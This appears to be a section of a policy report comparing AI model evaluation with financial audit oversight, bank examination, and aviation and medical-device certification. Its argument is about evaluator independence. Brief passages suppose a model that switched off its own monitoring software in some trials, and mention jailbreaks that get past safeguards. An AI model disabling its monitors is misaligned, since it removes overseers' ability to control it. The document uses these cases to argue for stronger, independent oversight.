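Commitments can also help address the risk that an evaluator may test one model while customers get another. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a method in which a provider commits to a model and then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that each response came from it. The user's computer can check the proof without learning the model's weights.

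An evaluator could record the commitment for the model it tested, and customers could then check the replies they receive against it. If the developer had swapped in a cheaper model, it couldn't produce a valid proof. The same method could support part of METR's estimate by proving that the answers behind a benchmark score came from the unreleased model that Anthropic named. It couldn't confirm anything METR learned from interviews or forecasts. A proof about the model also wouldn't show that the model is safe, or that the provider had switched on the filters around it.

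Anthropic and its academic and industry partners have built FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the provider needs about 39 minutes to make a commitment to the model, which covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and a computer can check it in about 17 seconds. Producing proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model normally. Users also have to trust the software to some extent, because the team has formally proved that the protocol is sound but doesn't guarantee that the running code matches it exactly. Someone has to compare the two by hand.

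No provider will prove every reply at that cost, but proving a sample might be enough. If a provider could produce proofs on request afterwards, an evaluator could collect replies as an ordinary customer and demand proofs for a random sample. Proving one reply in a thousand would add only about 7–9% to the provider's computing bill. If the provider had used a different model for a share *s* of its replies, the chance of catching it with *n* proofs would be 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With 60 proofs, an evaluator would have a 95% chance of catching a provider that swapped models for one reply in twenty, but only a 6% chance if it did so for one in a thousand.

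## How does financial auditing hold auditors to account?

A cryptographic proof can show which model answered a question, but not whether the evaluator asked good questions or reported the answers fairly. Investors face a similar problem when they rely on an auditor's opinion about records they will never see, because the company that keeps the records also pays the auditor. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board addresses this by inspecting auditors' own files. Congress created the board in 2002, after a system in which auditors mostly checked one another had failed badly.

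### The rules auditors work under

Accounting standards set rules for how a company calculates the figures it reports. If a software firm sells a three-year subscription for $36 million, it generally has to record $12 million of revenue each year. Auditing standards set rules for how the auditor checks those figures, for instance by reading a sample of contracts and writing directly to the customers.

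The auditor looks for material errors, meaning those large enough to affect an investor's decisions. A common starting threshold is 5% of pre-tax profit, or $10 million for a company that earns $200 million before tax. A smaller error can still be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit.

American standards require auditors to record their work in enough detail for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand what the team did, what it found and why it reached its conclusions. The firm keeps these working papers for seven years. It also signs either an opinion, which can be clean, qualified (clean except for a stated problem) or adverse, or a statement that it couldn't reach one. The firm names the partner in charge in a public filing.

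The audit committee of a listed American company, rather than its managers, formally appoints the auditor, sets the fee and settles disputes between the auditor and the managers. The committee's members are directors with no other paid role at the company, but the company still pays the auditor. The auditor may not keep the company's books, design its accounting software or run its internal audit, and the committee must approve other services in advance.

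### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Several of these rules date from the collapse of Enron, an energy company that hid debts and inflated profits through partnerships it kept off its books. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Carl Bass, a partner who advised Andersen's audit teams on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen took Bass off the account.

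When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, began to investigate Enron, Andersen's staff shredded documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then Andersen had no audit business left. Its collapse left four firms auditing most large companies, so regulators have good reason to hesitate before closing another. Even fewer organisations can do a deep evaluation of an AI system, so anyone who disciplines them will face the same difficulty.

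Before Enron, the big audit firms reviewed each other's quality controls. Deloitte reviewed those of Andersen, Enron's auditor, and published a favourable opinion in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy. Deloitte may have followed the procedure, but a firm has reason to be lenient with a rival when a rival will soon review its own work. AI evaluators would have much the same incentive if they relied on peer review.

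Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, soon after another enormous fraud was discovered at WorldCom, a telecoms company that Andersen also audited. The Act put audit committees in charge of hiring auditors and banned auditors from doing most of the lucrative non-audit work for the companies they audited. It required lead partners to hand over each client after five years, and set a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

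### How the PCAOB checks an audit firm

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States, so a firm that loses its registration can no longer do those audits. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. It can fine firms and individual accountants, suspend them or bar them permanently.

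The inspectors choose some audits and read parts of the working papers. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes one audit of a consumer goods company, identified only as "Issuer A". Deloitte hadn't tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that some of the company's units used to record revenue, and one of its samples was too small. Part I.A of the PCAOB's reports lists audits like this one, in which the firm signed an opinion without enough evidence. The company's accounts may still be right, but the inspectors often can't tell, because they see only what the auditor kept and what the company published, and have no direct access to the company's managers or books.

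The firm gets a draft of the report and has 30 days to challenge it. The PCAOB then has to publish its findings on individual audits, but by law it keeps criticisms of the firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them. In March 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published previously secret criticisms from an older report because the firm had missed the deadline.

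### What the deficiency rates mean

Ho and Flook (2026) report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency has fallen quickly at the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
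| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the Big Four, the first four firms in the table, was 8% in 2025. It was 12% in 2020 and then more than doubled before falling, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Smaller firms do much worse. In March 2025 the PCAOB expected a 2024 rate of 39% across all the firms it inspected, and 61% among small firms outside the big global networks.

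These figures don't show what share of all audits is deficient. Of the 64 Deloitte audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2025, it chose 48 because they looked risky and 12 at random, while a team that studies particular topics chose the other four. Choosing risky audits should push the reported deficiency rate up, but reading only parts of each audit pushes it down. All three deficient audits were among the risky ones. The clean record of the 12 random audits is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if a fifth of Deloitte's audits were deficient, a random sample of 12 would include none of them about 7% of the time.

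The PCAOB also warns against comparing years or firms, because it inspects a different mix each time. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the profession's view, cautions that the findings aren't a comprehensive assessment of a firm. Both warnings are fair, and they apply to favorable results as well as unfavorable ones.

EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, is sceptical in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). He calculates a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance alone explains the Big Four's drop from 20% to 8%, and that the earlier trend would have led to 14% or 17%. The PCAOB published a study of the previous year's smaller improvement but did not explain this one. It also dated the four reports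 weeks apart, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. Kramer suspects that firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

Kramer's evidence shows that something changed, but not whether auditing improved or inspections became more lenient. The PCAOB could help answer this by publishing how many draft findings it dropped at each firm, which wouldn't identify any client.

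### Who holds the PCAOB to account?

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's board and must approve its budget and standards, as Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026–2030, seeks public feedback* explains. This lets elected governments steer the PCAOB. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it, but the Senate dropped the proposal. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. It cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million and the chair's pay by 52%, according to CFO Dive. Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the board has approved a smaller budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs SEC approval.

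The PCAOB is also disciplining auditors less. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the board's penalties halved in 2025 to about $17.6 million, and that it had settled most of that year's cases before its previous chair was forced out in July. In June 2026 the board proposed no longer requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it planned to close its office for investors' concerns, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

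The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use firms' own internal assessments to find the riskiest audits. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that he said this could lead to more inspections. A firm probably knows where its weak audits are, but inspectors who rely on its assessments will tend to miss whatever the firm missed or left out, so the random selections become more important.

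Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that the law should fix such a body's funding and set a minimum number of random inspections, so that a government that dislikes it would have to change the law openly rather than just cut its resources.

### What Wirecard's auditor didn't check

In June 2020 Wirecard, a German payments company in the country's main share index, admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held in bank accounts in the Philippines probably didn't exist. It filed for insolvency within days. EY had given Wirecard's accounts clean audit opinions for about a decade.

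Auditors normally check a cash balance by asking the bank directly. The Financial Times found that EY, Wirecard's auditor, hadn't done this between 2016 and 2018 for large sums supposedly held at a bank in Singapore. It had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. EY said that an elaborate fraud had deceived it, but asking the bank would probably have exposed the problem years earlier.

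The authorities did little better. When the newspaper reported suspicions about Wirecard in 2019, Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting against the shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. The country's audit oversight body did not punish EY until 2023, after shareholders had lost nearly everything. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking new audit clients among listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

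Germany had adequate standards for checking cash and a body to oversee auditors, but neither helped while EY accepted its client's evidence and nobody noticed. AI evaluators also regularly accept evidence from the companies they evaluate. METR, for example, accepted Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models. Nothing suggests that those scores were false, but METR didn't check them independently, which an AAL-3 audit would require.

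### Examiners who work inside the bank

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners rather than auditors. The US government stations teams of examiners full-time at the largest banks. They read internal reports, meet managers and follow problems over months, whereas an auditor mostly works towards an opinion on one year's accounts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that embedding evaluators "has precedent in the banking industry", a passage quoted by Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

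The two arrangements give the visitors similar desks but very different powers.

| | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Right to be there | Federal law | Anthropic's agreement |
| Access to records | Any record of the bank's business | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team |
| Questions to staff | Can question them under oath | Interviews by consent |
| Obstruction | A crime, with up to five years in prison | METR can report it |
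| Response to unsafe practices | The regulator can order changes, impose fines and remove managers | METR can publish its findings |
| Who can end the arrangement | The government | Anthropic |
| What the public learns | Very little, because examination findings are confidential by law | METR's report, after any redactions |

Regulators use these powers. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until the bank fixed its controls, and lifted the limit only in 2025. A bank can escape a particular supervisor by changing its type of licence, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007, but another government supervisor then takes over.

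Gyges, a critic who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and that about 35 employees can't keep watch on a company with thousands. Anthropic has since announced the October terms, which give up any veto over publication. That answers part of the criticism, but not the point about authority. Gyges goes too far in calling the comparison a malicious lie, because Amodei used it to explain why evaluators should work inside the company, and it is reasonable for that purpose.

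Redactions damage METR's work more than secrecy damages an examiner's, for the reason given in the last row of the table. An examiner who finds that a bank is taking reckless risks can keep the finding secret and still get the bank to stop. METR has no such power, so its influence comes almost entirely from what it publishes. When Anthropic redacted the October assessment, there was no regulator to act on the full version.

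Supervisors with legal powers may not use them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the supervisors hadn't acted forcefully enough. People who spend every day inside a company may come to share its view of what is normal. Embedded evaluators face the same risk, and they also have to worry that the company may not invite them back.

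### Which parts would work for AI?

Financial auditors have several advantages over AI evaluators. Companies record every transaction twice, so the totals must balance, and an auditor can start by investigating any balance that looks wrong. False books can also balance, as Wirecard's did, but its auditor could still have asked a bank whether the money existed, whereas nobody outside an AI developer can confirm that a model won't deceive its users next month.

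The difference is easy to exaggerate, however, because accounts also contain many estimates, such as how many borrowers will default. Auditors judge these by examining the data and assumptions behind them. The PCAOB's most serious findings usually concern missing evidence rather than a proven error. An inspector could therefore start checking AI evaluators before anyone agrees on how safe a model must be. The inspector might find, for instance, that an evaluator drew a firm conclusion from too few tasks, or accepted a developer's summary without asking for the logs.

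Working papers are the obvious place to start, since inspectors need records to review. Evaluators already keep much of this material, and the accountants' test of whether an experienced outsider could follow the file would work for them almost unchanged. As with a sealed evidence file, the inspector might have to read some of it on the developer's premises.

Limits on auditors' other business with clients would also transfer to AI evaluation, though they might be unpopular. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, makes money by helping companies deploy AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluations. A young field needs investment on that scale. But American rules generally bar auditors from having direct business relationships with clients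 beyond the ordinary purchase of goods and services, so a financial auditor in a similar position would at least need legal advice before signing such an agreement.

Rotation needs some adjustment for AI evaluators. Five years is a long time to work beside the people you assess, and several generations of AI models can be released in that time. Replacing about a third of an embedded team each year would bring in new people without losing everyone who knows the company's systems. Rotating whole organisations, as the European Union generally requires of auditors after ten years, makes little sense while so few organisations can do the work. Germany had let companies keep the same auditor for longer if they put the job out to tender, but ended that exception after the Wirecard scandal.

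Clean opinions and penalties for wrong ones can't yet be carried over to AI safety evaluations, because the field has no agreed definition of a material error. Suppose an evaluator gets past a model's safeguards once in 10,000 attempts. Hardly anyone would call the safeguards unsound if the result was an insulting poem, but if it was workable instructions for spreading a dangerous virus, that single success could matter more than all the failures. Accountants can scale the threshold to a company's profit, but AI evaluators have no comparable figure. Until someone sets thresholds for particular harms, an evaluator can honestly sign a statement of what it did and found, as accountants do in an agreed-upon procedures engagement, but it has no basis for a clean opinion on a model's safety.

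## How do aviation and medical-device regulators rely on private assessors?

Aviation regulators have held for decades that a fault that could destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. AI evaluators have no agreed threshold for a serious failure. But regulators leave much of the checking to others. In the United States, aircraft manufacturers' own employees do most of it on the government's behalf. In the European Union, manufacturers choose and pay the private firms that check their medical devices. Both systems have failed badly, and governments have since tightened them.

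### How an airliner gets approved

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, gives three main approvals. A type certificate approves a design, a production certificate approves the manufacturer's system for building it, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to fly. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer works out how each system could fail and rates how serious each failure would be. The rating determines how rare the failure must be and how much work must go into the software.

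| Worst effect of a failure | Rough limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major: much smaller safety margins or a much busier crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
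| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | No fixed limit | D | 26 | 2 |
| No effect on safety | None | E | 0 | 0 |

Nobody can test an aircraft long enough to confirm the strictest limit, which is less than one failure in a billion hours. Confirming it with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the reliability of the parts, and they install backups. If a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, two sensors that fail independently will both be wrong in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours.

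Spares don't help much with software, because two copies of a program have the same bugs. The software levels in the table come from DO-178C, a 2011 industry standard for writing and testing aviation software. Suppose a program acts only when the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the nose is too high. At level A, tests must show that each of those three conditions can change the outcome by itself. At level C, the tests only have to run every line of code. A check counts as independent if someone other than the author does it, even if that person works for the same company.

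Compliance with DO-178C mainly shows that software does what its requirements specify. If those requirements are dangerous, a company can meet every objective in the standard and still build a dangerous aircraft.

### Boeing employees who work for the FAA

The FAA has delegated checks to manufacturers for more than 50 years, because its staff is limited and manufacturers know their products best. Its current programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2005. Under this programme, Boeing employees known as authorised representatives examine Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf, and Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA still issues the type certificate and remains responsible for it.

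In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to government figures in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) therefore overstates aviation's independence when it contrasts AI companies, which test themselves or choose their testers, with aircraft manufacturers, which it says face independent testing and certification.

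The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical for itself. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, but 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the plane. It at first kept approval of two safety assessments that covered the plane's new flight-control software, but in December 2016 it let Boeing approve one. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing.

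### What Boeing didn't tell the FAA

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position made the plane less stable in some extreme manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on two planes, and the pilots lost control and crashed, killing 346 people.

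In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test but no rule required them to tell the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them did.

MCAS could originally move the plane's horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move it by 2.5 degrees. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee couldn't establish whether the technical pilot knew about it, and a jury acquitted the pilot of fraud in 2022. AIN's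 *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports a government finding that Boeing hadn't submitted certification documents on the changes to MCAS.

Boeing denies hiding MCAS and told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed the system to the FAA by name and described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA some of this information. But it also found minutes of a 2013 meeting in which Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan.

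Boeing's safety rating may have mattered more than the missing documents. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would quickly counter it. For a fleet that flies a million hours a year, the limit for major failures is about ten a year, which a design with a single sensor can meet. The limit for catastrophic failures is one in a thousand years, and FAA rules forbid any design in which a single fault could cause one. If Boeing had believed its test pilot, it would have needed a second sensor. The MCAS Boeing had built for an Air Force tanker had at least two.

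### How the inquiries explained it

The House committee's report, written by Democratic staff, blames concealment at Boeing and an FAA that had grown too close to the company. An international panel of aviation authorities put more weight on how information reached the FAA. It found that Boeing had described MCAS in fragments to separate groups, so nobody at the FAA could see what the whole system did. The panel thought FAA engineers would probably have demanded a special review if they had known the details.

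The Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG) concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. This is perhaps the most worrying finding, because it means that better compliance wouldn't have prevented the crashes. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary nevertheless defended delegation as essential, with some justification. The FAA could hardly hire enough engineers to replace Boeing's, and some of the authorised representatives did spot the danger. One asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS, but the question stayed inside Boeing.

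In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Unlike those representatives, METR's staff at Anthropic aren't paid by the company they assess, so they can speak more freely, but they know its systems less well than the people who built them. An AI developer could combine some of that freedom with inside knowledge by letting its own safety staff report directly to an outside evaluator, with legal protection for doing so.

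### The 2020 reform and delegation today

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can override the pilots. The FAA must approve each authorised representative and assign its own advisers to them. It can't delegate its review of a critical new design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. The Act also provides for larger fines on manufacturers that pressure representatives. Larger fines seem necessary, since Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that Boeing settled two cases of alleged pressure in 2021 for about $1.2 million in total.

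The Act also set up an expert panel on delegation. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

A check may not be independent even when the regulator takes the work back from the manufacturer. When the FAA recertified the 737 MAX in 2020, it made the compliance findings on the design changes itself instead of delegating them, according to HSToday. Senate Commerce Committee staff still reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

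The FAA has since examined new versions of the plane much more closely. In August 2026 it approved the smaller MAX 7 after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It approved production of the larger MAX 10 in October, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

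Boeing has also regained the right to issue airworthiness certificates, which the FAA withdrew for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks, as the FAA (2025) had announced. The two found similar production quality, so the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue all the certificates from 20 July 2026. In May 2025, it had already renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the FAA also raised its limit on 737 MAX production from 38 to 47 a month. The limit dates from January 2024, when a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines plane in midair.

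Alternating weeks between Boeing's inspectors and the FAA was a sensible trial, although Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA would compare their results. The trial covered only the final check on each finished plane. Every 737 MAX with the original MCAS could have passed that check, because the fault was in the approved design. The FAA's own oversight is also open to question, since DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found those processes ineffective.

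AI developers could run a similar trial. An outside evaluator would repeat a random tenth of a developer's safety tests, without telling the developer in advance which ones. The evaluator would repeat more of them if its results began to differ from the developer's.

### Why someone else investigates crashes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency separate from the FAA, leads the investigation of major American air accidents because the FAA may have helped to cause them. The NTSB can demand evidence, but it can't fine anyone or ground a plane. It publishes the probable cause of each accident and makes recommendations. Courts can't use its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so its investigators can concentrate on preventing future accidents.

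The NTSB regularly criticises the FAA. After batteries caught fire on two Boeing 787s in 2013, it found that Boeing's safety assessment had left out the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA hadn't noticed. After the Alaska Airlines accident, it blamed weak FAA oversight as well as Boeing's failures in the factory. The NTSB relies on the manufacturer for technical help, much as an AI evaluator relies on a developer, but it has a right to the evidence whether or not the manufacturer wants to cooperate.

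Regulators have to act before investigations end. After the first 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots of an emergency procedure and let the planes keep flying. The second crash came about three months after that analysis.

American states are starting to make AI developers report serious incidents, but these reports give only the developer's own account. An independent investigator would need the right to take logs before anyone could delete them, and the right to publish the cause of an incident even if a government agency had contributed to it.

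### Europe's notified bodies

The EU has no equivalent of the FAA for most medical devices. Manufacturers can certify the simplest products, such as ordinary bandages, themselves. For riskier ones, such as pacemakers, they hire a notified body, which is a certifier, usually private, designated by a national government. It inspects the manufacturer's quality system and reviews technical and clinical evidence, in more depth for riskier devices. A device it certifies can be sold throughout the EU, so a weak certifier in one country can endanger patients in every member state.

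In 2010 French inspectors found that the company PIP had filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, although a German notified body had certified its quality system. PIP had known when the certifier's inspectors were coming and hidden the evidence. A few years later, Dutch journalists ran what was in effect a proficiency test of certifiers, which governments had not done. They invented a surgical mesh made from the netting of a bag of mandarins and found certifiers that saw no major obstacle to approving it.

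The EU's stricter Medical Device Regulation passed in 2017 and took effect in 2021. Notified bodies must inspect manufacturers at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Certificates last up to five years. National authorities review each notified body annually, and experts from other countries help assess a body before a government designates it. A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and must disclose earlier refusals.

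Every notified body had to qualify again under the new rules, and many didn't try. Around 80 had operated a decade earlier, but only about 20 were ready when the regulation took effect. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications, and notified bodies had issued only about 2,000 certificates. Some manufacturers withdrew older products rather than pay for new assessments. To prevent shortages, the EU postponed the deadlines for existing devices to 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. The number of notified bodies has since risen to about 50.

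In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax the regulation. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, routine inspections could be less frequent, and inspectors would arrive unannounced only when they had a specific reason. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree before this becomes law. Replacing fixed expiry dates with regular reviews seems reasonable for a simple device that hasn't changed in 20 years. Limiting surprise visits is harder to defend after PIP, because inspectors may have no reason to suspect a manufacturer until they visit unannounced.

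Illinois could face a similar bottleneck in 2028, when several large AI developers will need auditors at once. The EU's experience suggests qualifying the auditors well before the first audits are due, and starting with the systems that could do the most harm.

### How the FDA uses outsiders

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) itself decides whether a device can be sold. The riskiest devices generally need clinical evidence. Most moderate-risk devices need only be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. For some of these, a manufacturer can pay an accredited outside reviewer to examine the application and send the FDA a recommendation. The FDA then aims to decide within 30 days. Few manufacturers use this route, partly because for years the FDA often repeated the reviewers' work, so paying for an outside review saved little time.

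A separate programme accredits laboratories to check, for example, whether a device is electrically safe and whether its materials harm living tissue. If an accredited laboratory has done the test, the FDA usually accepts a summary instead of the full report. In 2024 the FDA warned manufacturers that some outside laboratories had fabricated data or copied results from tests of other devices, which shows why such a programme is needed.

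Regulators can use private assessors more safely when government keeps the final decision, because one laboratory's error doesn't automatically put a product on the market. For AI, a government body could leave most testing to private evaluators and examine a random sample of their work in full. It would need enough skilled staff to recognise a bad test.

### Approving a product that keeps changing

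AI products may change every few weeks, so Brundage and colleagues suggest combining occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as company governance, with extra reviews after major releases or incidents and automated monitoring of anything that changes quickly.

Since a change in the law in 2022, manufacturers of medical AI can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will test each one and assesses the risks. For a program that detects strokes in brain scans, the plan might let the manufacturer release a version retrained on scans from new hospitals, provided that it still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. Using the program to look for tumours would need a new application. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that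 continue to learn.

A plan for a general-purpose model could allow small changes to a safety filter after automatic tests, require an evaluator to check any further training, and treat a new base model as a new product. Each version should have to perform as well as the one the evaluator originally approved. If each update could be one percentage point worse than the last, a filter that initially blocked 99% of attacks could block only 79% after 20 updates without failing a test.

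Incremental changes to approved products have caused problems in both industries. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of a plane certified in 1967, and the FAA let Boeing leave out a modern crew-alerting system because adding one would have been too expensive. One of DOT OIG's open recommendations is to update the rule for changed aircraft. DePuy's ASR XL metal hip reached American patients without a clinical trial because it resembled earlier devices, which resembled still earlier ones. DePuy recalled it in 2010.

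### Where the comparison breaks down

AI regulators could also adopt aviation's practice of checking more where a failure would do more harm. An agent that can change the settings of a power grid needs much more testing than a chatbot that answers questions about train times, so a regulator could require a higher AI Assurance Level for the agent.

The developer shouldn't make the final decision on its system's danger rating, because that rating determines how much work it has to do. Evaluators should check the rating first, including its assumptions about how people will behave. Boeing assumed that pilots would react in time. An AI developer might assume that employees who supervise its agents will notice a dangerous action. An evaluator could test this by planting 50 such actions among the agents' ordinary work and counting how many the supervisors stop.

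Evaluators also need to test the system as people will use it. Aerospace standards call for evidence from the level where a fault could occur, so evaluators must test the whole system to check for system-level faults. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which more than 57% of the measures for responsible AI examined the model and only 3% examined the full system.

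Even good tests won't give a general-purpose model the equivalent of a type certificate. The makers of an airliner or a pacemaker know what it is for, so they can list most of the ways it might fail. But the same AI model might write poetry, diagnose an illness and search a bank's network for weaknesses. Engineers can also trace each line of aviation software to a requirement, while nobody can do that for the billions of numbers that make up a model.

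Failure rates are also less informative when someone is trying to cause the failure. Publishing instructions doesn't change how often a sensor fails by chance, but a method for getting past a model's safeguards that works once in a million attempts might work for thousands of people within days. Aviation treats deliberate attacks such as hijacking separately and doesn't assign them a rate per flight hour.

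Certification like that used for aircraft and medical devices therefore suits products built on AI models better than it suits the models themselves. A hospital's tool for summarising patient records has a defined purpose, users an evaluator can observe, and mistakes a doctor can recognise. For the underlying model, evaluators can report only on particular dangers, and regulators would have to decide how long to rely on each report and when new abilities or new methods of attack require another test.

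## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

A company that makes pacemakers for the European market chooses and pays the private body that certifies them. AI developers also choose their evaluators and often offer to pay them. Who chooses and pays the evaluator matters most when the results are unfavorable to the developer.

Suppose that five days before a developer plans to release a model, its outside evaluator finds that the model switched off the software monitoring it in 3 of 40 long trials. A fix would take six weeks and cost the developer $300 million in lost sales. The evaluator thinks the danger is probably real, but a reader sympathetic to the developer could attribute the three failures to a quirk of the test.

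An evaluator can please the developer without lying. It can ask for another 100 trials, which will finish after the release, or state an unfavorable result accurately but deep in a long report. An outsider would struggle to tell either choice from ordinary scientific caution.

### How evaluators come to depend on developers

The most obvious reason for an evaluator to be lenient with a developer is money. An evaluator that earns 40% of its income from one developer may have to lay off staff if that developer doesn't hire it again. It is financially independent only if it could lose the developer's support without much harm. That support includes non-cash help, such as free use of models that would otherwise cost millions of dollars.

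An evaluator that takes no money from the developer may still need the developer's help to work. Only the developer can supply an unreleased model or the records of how staff use it, so the work ends if the developer stops cooperating. An evaluator is operationally independent if it can finish its work and publish the results against the developer's wishes.

Personal independence concerns the individuals who do the work. They may have friends or a spouse at the developer, own its shares, or hope to work there. Developers generally pay much better than nonprofits, so a researcher has a reason not to annoy a possible future employer.

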